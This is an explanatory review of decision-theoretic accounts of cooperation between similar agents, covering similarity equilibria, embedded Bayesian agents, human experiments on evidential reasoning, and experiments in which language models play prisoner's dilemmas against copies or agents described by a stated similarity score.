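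A second theorem covers symmetric games in which each act adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. If the measure of difference meets a few intuitive conditions, only one equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is better for one player without being worse for the other. That equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, so in the prisoner's dilemma both must cooperate with the same probability.

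Getting agents to learn to cooperate proved harder than showing that cooperation can be stable. In the paper's experiments, two neural networks took turns training to do as well as possible against the other's current policy. Networks that started with random policies generally ended up defecting against each other. A policy gains nothing by responding to similarity if its opponent doesn't respond to it too, so neither network gained much by starting to. The researchers then pretrained policies to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against randomly generated opponents. When two of these policies then trained against each other, they reached equilibria in which the similarity score sustained partial cooperation.

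### Agents that predict their own choices

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* receive no score and have to infer how similar they are. An ordinary Bayesian agent divides its credence among possible environments and revises it as it makes observations, but doesn't treat its own acts as evidence about which environment it is in. An embedded Bayesian agent divides its credence among what the paper calls universes. Each universe is a hypothesis about everything, including other agents and the agent's own behaviour, so the agent learns from its own acts as well as its observations.

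Suppose the agent has seen a history h and is considering an act a. It gives an observation e the probability

P(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a), summed over the possible universes λ

where w(λ | h, a) is its credence in universe λ on the supposition that it performs a. If the agent thinks that another player may be its copy, supposing that it cooperates makes it more confident of universes in which both of them cooperate. Within each universe, neither player's act influences what the other does in the same round. The two are linked only by the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in. If every universe is deterministic, each act rules out all the universes in which the agent would have acted differently, and so the agent behaves as if it were choosing which universe to live in.

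The paper illustrates this with two such agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. They have the same beliefs and break ties in the same way, so they always make the same choice, but they don't know this at the start. Let α be an agent's initial credence that the other player has the same policy. If the other player doesn't, the agent regards its policy as an independent draw from some pool of policies. Suppose both players have defected in every round so far, and let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the pool would have done so. The agent's credence that it faces a copy is then

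α / (α + (1 − α)m)

A copy would certainly make the same next choice as the agent, while an independent player's choice is unrelated to the agent's. The agent's credence that the other player is a copy therefore equals the increase in the probability of that player cooperating if the agent cooperates. The agent switches to cooperation when this credence exceeds 1/2.

For example, suppose α is 10%, one in twenty policies in the pool always defects, and the rest are equally likely to cooperate or defect in each of the first few rounds. With each round of mutual defection, the agent's credence that it faces a copy rises, from 10% to 17%, then to 28%, 40% and 50.4%. Both agents cooperate in the fifth round and in every round after that.

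If α were only 4%, the agents would never cooperate. Their credence would level off at about 45%, because an independent player that always defects would explain the record almost as well as a copy would. Two exact copies can therefore make the same choice in every round and never become confident enough that they are copies to cooperate.

### When their beliefs converge

The paper proves a general theorem about embedded agents in infinitely repeated games where the players can see each other's past acts. The theorem assumes that each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth. An agent meets this condition if it gives any positive credence to the universe it actually inhabits, which includes its own true policy. Each agent must also give positive probability to every possible course of play. Otherwise, an agent couldn't work out what to expect from an act it was sure it wouldn't perform.

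Under these conditions, the agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one by its own beliefs when it treats its actions as evidence, and its predictions are correct. More precisely, for every ε > 0 there is a finite time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, each agent's policy is best in this sense and the probabilities it gives to future events are within ε of the true ones.

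The grain of truth is hard to guarantee because an agent's policy depends on its beliefs. Suppose one agent adds another's true policy to the list of policies it considers possible. Its own best policy may then change to one the other agent hadn't considered. If the other agent adds that policy to its list, its best policy may change too. The paper solves this problem for idealised agents by proving that a predictor exists that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. With this predictor, the agents can start from a prior that covers every universe a computer program could describe.

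An agent can correctly predict what will happen and still be wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Two agents that always cooperate, each convinced that the other would defect if it defected itself, meet both requirements. They would meet them even if they had nothing in common and the conviction was false, since neither ever defects to find out. The paper also defines a non-subjective embedded equilibrium, in which all the agents judge untried acts by the same probability distribution over how their policies might be related. That distribution comes from outside the theory, for example from knowing that a designer trained one program by having it play against itself.

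A companion result shows that the cooperation depends on linking beliefs about oneself to beliefs about others. If an agent's initial beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about its environment, its acts give it no evidence about other players, and it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if such agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, they eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In the example above, independent beliefs correspond to α = 0, and the agents defect for ever.

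Linked beliefs are not enough for cooperation either. The paper considers a causal version of its agents, which would revise their beliefs after making observations but not when supposing that they perform an act. Such an agent could start with the same beliefs as an evidential agent, become almost certain that it faced its copy, and still defect in every round. The paper adopts the evidential version because it makes new ways of cooperating possible and because it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. The evidential rule is therefore an assumption, and the theorems describe its consequences.

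*A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to agents built on foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots. These agents also predict their own future actions and what they will observe. The paper uses embedded agents to explain why foundation-model agents cooperate in simple social dilemmas.

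### Why simple worlds contain similar agents

An agent might expect others to resemble it because they share a designer or have arrived at the same solution to the same problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds a more general reason, based on Occam's razor. A Solomonoff prior gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the weight.

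A description of a universe with two different agents has to describe each of them. If the agents are copies, it needs only one agent's description and a short instruction to use it twice. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated agents take about 2,000 and two copies take only slightly more than 1,000. The universe with copies therefore has nearly 2^1000 times as much weight as a universe with any particular pair of unrelated agents. Agents that share only some of their workings also shorten the description, but by less.

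The paper uses mutual information to measure how much, on average, learning an agent's policy would reveal about its environment. It proves that this amount is always above zero under a Solomonoff prior, so an agent that starts from this prior can't treat its own policy as irrelevant to what others will do.

This is far from showing that the agent should expect to meet copies. Pairs of different agents vastly outnumber pairs of copies, and their small weights add up, so copies could still be unlikely. The agents with an α of 4% believed in some similarity and still defected. Mutual information also includes every kind of dependence, so it would be high for an agent that expected others to do the opposite of what it did.

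The paper also argues for linked beliefs on the grounds that they improve predictions. Linked beliefs predict at least as well as the same beliefs without the links, on average across all the universes an agent thinks possible, weighted by its credences. A causalist can accept this argument and still defect.

### The similarity equilibrium

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* offers a much simpler theory to describe how language models respond in experiments to information about their similarity. The theory applies to symmetric games and represents similarity as a number b between 0 and 1. If one player switches to a different strategy, the other makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise keeps its original strategy. A strategy that both players follow is a similarity equilibrium if neither expects to gain by switching.

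Suppose both players are cooperating and getting 2 each. An agent that switches to defection gets 1 if the other player switches too and 3 if it doesn't, so it expects

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

This is at most 2 when b is at least 1/2, so mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium. Starting from mutual defection, an agent that switches to cooperation expects 2b, which is more than the 1 it gets now if b is above 1/2. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only similarity equilibrium when b is above 1/2, and mutual defection is the only one when b is below it. At exactly 1/2, every shared strategy is an equilibrium, including random ones. The threshold falls as cooperation becomes more valuable. For example, it would be 1/10 if mutual cooperation gave each agent 10 and a lone defector got 11.

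For the same payoffs, Soares and Fallenstein's calculation implied a threshold of 75%, but that threshold was for the probability that the two players' choices match. If b is 1/2 and the other player tosses a coin whenever it doesn't follow the agent, their choices match 75% of the time. But a high rate of agreement doesn't imply a high b. Two agents that each independently cooperate 90% of the time agree 82% of the time, even though b is zero. An agent that used their rate of agreement as b would cooperate when EDT recommends defecting.

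The theory takes b as given and assumes evidential reasoning. The paper acknowledges that a causal decision theorist who sees the similarity as only a correlation would defect whatever the value of b, and it doesn't claim to settle how an ideal agent should choose. One possible source of b is an embedded Bayesian agent's credence that it faces a copy, which plays the same role in the prisoner's dilemma.

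At b = 0, the other player never joins a switch, and the similarity equilibria are the Nash equilibria in which both players follow the same strategy. At b = 1, the other player always joins, as an exact copy would, so the equilibria are whichever shared strategies pay the most. The game of Chicken shows the change from one to the other. With the payoffs given earlier, each driver goes straight with probability

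(1 − b) / (10(1 + b))

This is 10% at b = 0, as in the Nash equilibrium, about 3.3% at b = 1/2, and zero for exact copies.

When b is close to 1, players in equilibrium do almost as well as copies would. In a two-player game, each player's payoff falls short of what the best shared strategy would give by at most (1 − b) times the range of possible payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma the range is 3, so at b = 0.95 the shortfall is at most 0.15. With n players the factor is 1 − bⁿ⁻¹, because all the others have to switch too. This guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows, but the b needed for cooperation needn't rise as quickly. Suppose each player can contribute 1 to a common pool, which grows by half before everyone shares it equally. Three players contribute if b is above 1/2, and the threshold rises only towards 2/3 as the group gets very large.

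Some games have no similarity equilibrium. One is a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 2, a loss −2 and a tie 1. If both players always choose rock, each gets 1. An agent that switches to paper gets 2 if the other player stays with rock and 1 if the other switches too. If b is the probability it gives to the other switching too, it expects 2 − b, which is more than 1 whenever b is below 1. The same applies to switching from paper to scissors or from scissors to rock. Randomising doesn't help, because players who randomise independently tie less often. If both pick at random, each expects 1/3, and either could expect more by choosing a single act that the other might choose too. So for any b strictly between 0 and 1, some switch looks profitable.

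The Traveler's Dilemma also has no equilibrium for some values of b, but the range is narrower, between 2/5 and 1/2. In this game, two sellers each set a price of 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the prices are equal, both sellers get that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets its own price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. At b = 0.45, if both sellers charge 5, each expects 5.1 from cutting its price to 4. Further cuts look profitable in the same way until both charge 2. Each then expects 2.25 from raising its price to 5, and the cycle starts again.

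## Experiments with people

Nobody has an exact copy, so psychologists cannot run the twin prisoner's dilemma on people. They can test the weaker claim that people treat their own choices as evidence about others who resemble them, and act on that evidence. Such experiments are hard to interpret because a player may also cooperate out of kindness, in the hope of getting something back, or by mistake.

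### Acts chosen for what they indicate

An experiment without a second player removes kindness and reciprocity as motives. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in circulating cold water, once before and once after exercise. Some were told that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others that such people tolerate it less well. In both groups, the students' tolerance shifted in the direction they now associated with a long life.

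Keeping an arm in cold water for longer doesn't lengthen anyone's life, so a CDT agent would take its arm out when the pain stopped being worth bearing. An FDT agent would do the same, because its life expectancy doesn't depend on what its decision function returns. The students acted more like an EDT agent that wants good news about its health.

But if a student holds on to look healthy, and knows it, the extra seconds are evidence of that wish, not of good health. The metatickle defence of EDT relies on the same point. The students could take comfort from the result only if they didn't admit to themselves what they were doing, so their behaviour may be wishful thinking rather than a considered use of evidence. Suggestion could also explain the extra seconds, since someone who expects the cold to hurt less may feel less pain.

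In Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment, 315 undergraduates each read one of two theories about which voters decide an election. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, an anonymous set of graduate students' notes, says each student imagined supporting one of two parties, each with four million supporters, in a country with four million independents. Under one theory, both parties' supporters would vote at equal rates, so the independents would decide the result. Under the other, the independents would split evenly, so the party with the higher turnout would win. A student's vote counts once under either theory, but more students said they would vote under the second, where voting would be a sign that like-minded people were voting too.

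This looks like the reasoning that Binmore rejected in his example of the voter with 10,000 political soulmates. According to Wikisum, however, students who read the turnout theory were also more likely to think that their decision would affect other supporters. That belief is false, but it gives anyone who holds it a causal reason to vote, so a CDT agent who held it would vote too. The turnout theory may also have made supporters feel needed, and saying that one would vote in an imaginary election takes no effort.

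### When the other player's move is unknown

Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma would defect after learning that the other player had defected, and also after learning that the other player had cooperated. According to the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, the player should then defect without knowing the other player's move. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) that many people violate this principle. They defected whenever they knew the other player's move, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it.

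Several of the usual explanations do not account for this behaviour. Players who wanted to return a favour would have cooperated when they knew the other player had cooperated. Kind players would not have become less kind on learning the other player's move. Wrong predictions about that move don't explain the behaviour either, because a player who prefers to defect whether the other player cooperates or defects has no causal reason to cooperate.

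EDT recommends this pattern to someone facing a similar player, because a player's own choice is evidence about the other's move only while that move is unknown.

Shafir and Tversky's simpler explanation is that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility in turn. They find the same failure in Wason's selection task, a puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. That puzzle has no other player for a choice to be evidence about, so people can evidently fail in this way without evidential reasoning. Telling players that their partner will decide by tossing a coin could separate the two explanations. Evidential reasoners should then defect, while people who hadn't thought through the possibilities might still cooperate.

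### Hofstadter's twenty friends

Hofstadter (1985), in *Sanity and Survival*, reported what twenty of his friends chose and why. His letter asked them to get as much money as possible for themselves and to consult nobody. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15.

Most of the defectors he quotes gave some form of the dominance argument. Sidney Nagel lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, since his choice would not affect anyone else's. Scott Buresh felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators, which was nearly correct. He then treated that number as fixed, calculated that defecting would pay more, and defected. Buresh used his own mind as evidence of what the others would do, but he didn't count the similarity as a reason to cooperate.

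None of the cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter quotes used his superrational argument. Chris Morgan tossed a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better with $3 from cooperating than with $10 from defecting. Charles Brenner didn't want an international magazine to record him as a defector. If Hofstadter had counted only the choices, he might have mistaken all three for superrational players.

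Hofstadter then invited the readers of *Scientific American* to enter a lottery as many times as they liked, for a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. He guessed that about 10,000 people had read his column closely. If all of them had been superrational, each would have rolled a die with 6,667 sides and entered once if a chosen number came up. Hofstadter would then have received one or two entries, and the average prize would have been nearly $520,000. Instead, more than 2,000 postcards and letters arrived. Of these, 1,133 were for a single entry, but 14 readers asked for a googolplex of entries (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), which reduced the prize to practically nothing.

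Hofstadter suspected that nearly everyone who sent a number above a million expected to be the only one doing so. If he was right, these readers failed to predict that others would have the same idea, and that failure explains their entries better than any view about how to use a match between their own decision and other people's. The count also leaves out most of the readers who behaved as he hoped, because those who rolled the die and lost had no reason to write in, though a few did.

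### Twins

Identical twins are the closest thing to human copies. *Cooperation and competition between twins* (Segal and Hershberger, 1999) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma played by 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged from about 11 to 83. Identical twins cooperated more often than fraternal twins and sustained cooperation better. *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity* (Loh and Elliott, 1998) also reports differences in cooperation and competition between 31 identical and 24 fraternal pairs of children in Singapore.

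Segal and Hershberger expected their result on evolutionary grounds, because identical twins are more closely related. A simple calculation shows that this explanation is hard to distinguish from one based on matching. In the game described earlier, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. A selfish EDT player cooperates only if doing so raises the probability that the other player cooperates by more than 1/2. A player who ignores matching but values the other's payoff at w times their own gains 2w − 1 by cooperating, so w also has to be above 1/2. Concern for the other player can therefore replace an equal amount of expected matching. Suppose that people weighted a relative's payoff by their genetic relatedness, which is 1 for identical twins and on average 1/2 for fraternal twins. Identical twins would then cooperate and fraternal twins would be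 indifferent, even if no twin thought about whether their choices would match.

Twins may also cooperate because the game is repeated, since a twin who defects in one round may suffer for it in the next, or at home afterwards. Segal and Hershberger also looked at whether the twins' choices were related to how similar their IQs were and how close they felt to each other. Twins with similar IQs might choose alike, and twins who feel close might care how the other does, but neither measure shows what a twin expected the other to do.

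When both players in a game want the same outcome, kindness and self-interest don't conflict. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* compared 53 identical pairs, 85 fraternal pairs and 42 pairs of "virtual twins", who are unrelated siblings of the same age. The children, aged 7 to 13, answered questions individually and while trying to coordinate with their sibling. Identical twins agreed significantly more overall than either other group, so having a sibling of the same age is not enough to produce the effect. Identical twins therefore have better grounds than other siblings for expecting a match. But two children who both like blue will both answer "blue" whether or not they expect to agree, and the study doesn't show how twins would act on such an expectation when cooperating requires a sacrifice.

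### Perceived similarity between strangers

The psychologist Ilan Fischer studies players who share neither genes nor a childhood. In his theory, which *The Role of Perceived Similarity in Social Dilemmas* sets out to test, cooperation depends on how likely a player thinks it is that the partner will make the same choice, and on a threshold set by the payoffs. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone, and let p be the perceived probability of a match. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when

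p × R + (1 − p) × S > p × P + (1 − p) × T

which can be rearranged as

p > (T − S) / (T − S + R − P)

This generalises the EDT thresholds for Lewis's and Hofstadter's payoffs, and like them it assumes that a match is equally likely whichever act the player chooses. Fischer offers it both as advice and as a description of how people behave.

In one experiment with 215 undergraduates, Fischer varied the threshold and how similar the players believed they were. The table shows how many cooperated.

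| Threshold | Low perceived similarity | High perceived similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 33% | 59% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 34% |

Fischer manipulated the players' sense of similarity, so their choices can't have caused it. But people tend to like those who resemble them, so similarity may have increased cooperation by creating goodwill rather than by leading players to expect matching choices.

In a later experiment, Fischer and his colleagues let 504 students form their own impressions of how similar their partners were. Pairs sat side by side and guessed whether sequences of symbols came from basketball shots or coin tosses, and each student saw half of the other's guesses. They then played a game once for money in separate cubicles. Among those who played a prisoner's dilemma, 73.6% cooperated when the threshold was 0.61 and 43.5% when it was 0.83. Of those who rated their partner in the lower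 half of a similarity scale, 46.8% cooperated, compared with 64.5% of those who chose the upper half. The corresponding figures in Chicken were 51.1% and 77.5%.

The effect of the threshold has a simpler explanation. The highest payoff was 20 and the lowest was 1 in every game, so raising the threshold from 0.61 to 0.83 meant reducing the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection from about 12 to about 4. Anyone who cared about the joint result would have had less reason to cooperate, whatever they thought of their partner. Zizzo and Tan, in *Perceived harmony, similarity and cooperation in 2 x 2 games*, found that measures of how far the players' interests conflict, some computed from the monetary payoffs alone, can predict average cooperation in games of this kind.

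The similarity ratings are also hard to reconcile with the exact rule. In any prisoner's dilemma the threshold is above 1/2, so a player who puts the chance of a match below 1/2 should defect. Nearly half of the students who gave low ratings cooperated. Fischer and his colleagues assume only that the chance of a match rises with the rating, not that the two are equal. This makes the result weaker evidence against the rule, but it also makes the rule harder to test. The students rated their partners after choosing, though before learning the outcome, so those who had cooperated may then have seen their partners as more like themselves.

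### Which comes first, the choice or the expectation

The order of choice and expectation matters even more for the theory of social projection, which holds that people expect others to choose as they do. *Social Projection as a Source of Cooperation* presents this expectation as ordinary inductive reasoning and argues that it explains how self-interested people come to cooperate and why the amount of cooperation changes with the payoffs. Toma and Woltin (2012), in *Motivational and Contextual Considerations Concerning the Social Projection Hypothesis*, discuss a version of the theory by Joachim Krueger, Theresa DiDonato and David Freestone, and praise it for addressing the puzzle of why so many people cooperate.

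On this account, a player makes two forecasts before choosing. Suppose someone playing for Hofstadter's payoffs thinks their partner is 75% likely to cooperate if the player cooperates and 25% likely if the player defects. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of $2.25 and defecting $2, so a selfish player who relies on these forecasts cooperates.

The objection is that people's expectations may come from their choices. Someone who cooperates out of kindness can reasonably treat their own choice as evidence of what people do, and so expect others to cooperate. They may also want to believe that their partner won't exploit them. Either way, cooperators would expect more cooperation than defectors, as projection theory predicts, but the expectation would not have influenced their decision. The same correlation would appear if people first formed an opinion of their partner and then cooperated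 only with those they trusted to cooperate.

To test the projection account, an experimenter could ask each player, before either chooses, how likely the partner is to cooperate if the player cooperates and if the player defects. A player who projects should give different answers, and the size of the difference should predict whether they cooperate, whereas a kind player or a reciprocator might give the same answer to both questions. The test would not be conclusive, since a player already leaning towards one choice might adjust both answers to fit it.

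Another approach uses a game in which expecting others to make one choice is a reason to make the other. In the volunteer's dilemma, one person has to bear a cost so that a group benefits. Krueger, Ullrich and Chen (2016), in *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, point out that people's decisions in this game should ideally be negatively correlated with what they expect of others, because there is no need to volunteer if someone else will. If volunteers nonetheless expected others to volunteer, that expectation would more probably be a result of their decision than a reason for it.

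Robots make useful partners too, because few people care how much a robot earns or expect it to think as they do. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against robots. Only 9.5% cooperated in the first round when the chance of another round was 10%, compared with 76% when it was 70%. Most of this cooperation therefore seems to have been aimed at doing better in later rounds. But some of it was a mistake, since people cooperated in 48% of first rounds across all the games, and the best strategy would have cooperated in 33%. Some cooperation between people is probably also a mistake, so a researcher who attributes all of it to either kindness or projection will overestimate that cause.

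### Why the data cannot settle which reasoning is correct

Experiments with better measures of what players expect could show how many people reason evidentially, and when, but not whether they are right to do so. Shafir and Tversky judged their players by the sure-thing principle and concluded that those who cooperated under uncertainty had reasoned badly. Supporters of social projection judge cooperators by the cooperators' own conditional expectations and conclude that they can be rational. Both could accept the same data. A causalist could even accept that everyone reasons evidentially and regard it as a common mistake, like misjudging probabilities.

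The players' earnings don't settle the matter either. Hofstadter's defectors each made $28 more than his cooperators, as a causal decision theorist would expect, but $14 less than each player would have made if all twenty had cooperated.

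## Experiments with language models

Language models can play the prisoner's dilemma against real copies of themselves. A developer can run the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in two separate conversations and give both the same prompt. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, exact copies must also have the same numerical precision and surrounding software.

Even these copies may choose differently, because a model usually samples each word of its answer from a probability distribution. If each copy cooperates with probability x, and their random draws are independent, two copies make the same choice with probability x² + (1 − x)². This is 100% when x is 0 or 1, but 58% when x is 0.7.

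If two copies of a model each cooperate independently with probability x, each has an expected payoff of 1 + x under Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, otherwise 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator). The best shared policy is therefore always to cooperate. But one copy's choice is evidence about the other's only while the first copy is unsure of x. If it already knew x, EDT would recommend defecting. An FDT agent doesn't have this problem, because it treats x itself as its choice.

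In most of the experiments, researchers tell a model how similar it is to the other player and observe what it does. In a few, the model has to estimate the similarity itself.

### How models play without information about their partner

Recent models nearly always defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if they know nothing about the other player. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models on this game and three related ones. The recent models defected throughout, whether large or small and whether or not they reasoned before answering. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives their average score as 0.072, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). Only GPT-4o, an older model, sometimes cooperated.

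When a model defects against an unknown partner, its later choices are easier to interpret than those of human players, because the defection shows little general goodwill. If the model starts to cooperate after learning that its partner decides as it does, the new information is probably the reason.

Models cooperate in some other settings. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between providers and between model generations. In *More at Stake* (2026), five models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with instructions to adopt a selfish or a cooperative persona. With no payoff above 1, all five cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative, but Claude and Gemini did the opposite at larger stakes. Multiplying every payoff by the same number makes no difference under CDT or EDT,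 so these models were responding to something other than expected utility. A cooperation rate measured with one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the model's behaviour with another.

### Telling a model that it faces itself

The simplest way to tell a model that its partner is a copy is to give the partner the model's own name. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, did this in a public goods game lasting 20 rounds. In each round, every player receives 10 points and can put any number of them into a common pool. The pool grows by 60%, and the players share it equally. With two players, a player loses 0.2 points for each point it contributes, and the other gains 0.8. Ignoring later rounds, a selfish EDT player should therefore contribute if each extra point it contributes leads it to expect more than an extra quarter of a point from its partner.

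Long and Teplica told models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves. The second statement was false in the two-player games, where GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. When the researchers told both players to be selfish, all four models contributed more if told they were playing themselves, by an average of 2 to 3.3 points a round. When the researchers told both players to put collective welfare first, all four contributed less if told this, by 0.4 to 2.8 points.

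Reasoning about a match could explain the increase but not the decrease, because a player that wants the best collective result should contribute whether or not its partner is a copy. Long and Teplica suspect that the models were responding to what they knew of their own abilities. Some models wrote that their opponent could reason as well as they could, which might make a cooperative player more wary of exploitation.

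The effect also depended on wording. When Long and Teplica repeated the games with rephrased instructions, without asking for reasoning or reminding the models each round whom they were playing, the average differences were at most 1.3 points. In a third study, four real copies of one model played together. Under the collective instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when told that the others were copies. Under the selfish instruction, being told this made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4's contributions, but Qwen3 contributed more. GPT-4o showed no significant effect under any instruction. Because the game is repeated, even a first-round contribution may be an attempt to encourage later contributions.

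When a model is told its partner's name, it learns both what the partner is and how the partner will probably decide. Za, Panos and Čuhel separated these two factors in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. When a partner's policy correlated with their own, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy. The researchers conclude that models which seem to favour themselves are responding to the correlation they infer.

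Models cooperated no more with a correlated copy than with a correlated stranger. This is some of the best evidence that models can cooperate because they expect matching decisions, and not because they care about their copies. However, the models did not all respond in the same way. Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families. This may be because some models associate rationality with dominance and others with superrationality.

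### A stated similarity from 0% to 100%

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* measures how similar another agent must be to a model before the model cooperates. The researchers gave nine models the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, and told them to maximise their own points. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, and defined similarity as how alike the two are in how they reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. They also said that the other agent had the same information. Each model answered ten times at every similarity level from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten.

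Six models always defected at a stated similarity of 0% and always cooperated at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-4o mixed its choices at every level and became only slightly more cooperative as stated similarity rose. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a stated similarity of 80%, but this fell to zero at higher levels. With only ten answers per level, the 70% figure has a standard error of up to about 15 percentage points.

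The results depend on how models interpret the percentage used to describe their similarity to their opponent. An early version of the prompt gave the percentage without explaining it. Some models interpreted it as a vague resemblance, some as the chance that the two players' answers were correlated, and others as the chance that both players drew their answers from the same distribution. The researchers rewrote the prompt until one interpretation predominated, but the models still made different assumptions about what the other player would do if it did not make the same decision.

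Most often, the models assumed that the other player would then follow its own rational strategy and defect. At 40% similarity, for instance, Qwen calculated that cooperating was worth 0.8 and defecting 1.0, and it defected. Under this assumption, cooperating is worth more than defecting above 50%. A few answers assumed instead that the other player would do the opposite. Claude Haiku did so at 80% and cooperated. Its calculation repeats Soares and Fallenstein's, which has a threshold of 75%. Models that switch between 60% and 80% could be making either assumption, or different ones in different answers.

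Kimi's answers at exactly 50% show how a model can make different decisions on the same problem. In two of them, it calculated that cooperating and defecting had the same expected payoff. It then cooperated in one, but defected in the other because defecting had the better worst case.

### Expecting a match and defecting anyway

GPT 5.4 mini defected even though it expected the other player to make the same choice. In one answer at 100% similarity, it worked through the payoffs, found that defecting dominates, and concluded that both players would defect because they reason in the same way. Like a CDT agent, it did not count the expected match as a reason to cooperate.

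Claude Haiku gave much the same argument at 100%. At 80%, its answers were divided between this argument and the expected-payoff calculation that favoured cooperating. This may explain why its cooperation rises and then falls. A score of 80% looks like a probability, so it may prompt a calculation, while a score of 100% may prompt the argument that both players will notice which act is dominant. No single decision theory would produce this pattern. An EDT agent that cooperates at 80% should also cooperate at 100%, and a CDT agent should defect at both.

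The researchers had another language model check the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Models often appealed to their own payoff at every level of similarity. Superrational arguments became more common as the similarity score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers. Few answers mentioned the players' total welfare. This fits the view that the models cooperated because they expected a match, but the instruction to maximise their own points would have discouraged them from writing about anyone else's. Long and Teplica also cite research showing that models' written reasoning doesn't always reflect how they reach their answers.

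The models' responses to changes in the payoffs provide evidence that does not rely on what they wrote. When the researchers made cooperation more valuable to the other player without increasing what the cooperating player gave up, the similarity equilibrium predicted that the threshold for cooperating would fall from 50% to 20% in one version and 10% in another. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began cooperating almost every time at between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or by 10 made no real difference, as the theory predicts. When Gemini reasoned for longer, it switched more sharply from defecting to cooperating, close to the predicted 50%. A model that had only learned to cooperate with similar players would have no reason to adjust its threshold when the payoffs changed.

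Other changes had effects that no theory predicts. "30% different" gives a model the same information as "70% similar", but when the researchers described the players by their differences, Gemma cooperated only at 0% different and Claude Haiku never cooperated. The behaviour of Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini hardly changed. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated some of the time when the researchers told them only that someone had computed a similarity score but it was unavailable.

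Adding a third player made cooperation much rarer. In a one-shot public goods game with three players, the predicted threshold for cooperation was still 50% similarity, but only Gemini cooperated at high rates from 60% upwards. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. One possible reason is that at 50% similarity there is only a 25% chance that both other players will do the same. A model that considers only that case leaves out the benefit of one other player cooperating.

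In the game of Chicken, most models swerved 90% of the time when told nothing about their similarity to the other driver, as in the Nash equilibrium. Almost any similarity score made them swerve more often. But at 0%, Gemma always went straight and Gemini did so 30% of the time, reasoning that a completely different driver would not make the same choice. They took 0% similarity to guarantee opposite choices, though it could equally mean the choices were unrelated. If two copies of Gemma both received this false score, both would go straight and crash.

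### Responding to meaningless scores

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it measures something relevant to the decision. To test whether models recognise this, the researchers told them that the score came from one of ten sources, ranging from the prisoner's dilemma itself to a questionnaire on career interests, and asked them to think hard about how important the source was. The source made little difference, and most models cooperated about as often as when they were not told where the score came from.

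Two of the sources were random. An outside process tossed a coin or rolled a die for each agent and recorded the results as that agent's answers, ignoring anything the agent wrote. The score was the percentage of tosses or rolls on which the two agents' records agreed. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that this score was no evidence of how the other player would decide, yet when it was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini and Claude Haiku treated these scores much like any others.

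People make similar mistakes. The paper cites a finding that they are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday, though this may be because a shared birthday creates some warmth towards the stranger. The models, however, were told to maximise their own points, so the word "similar" seems to have affected them directly, without any evidence that their choices would match.

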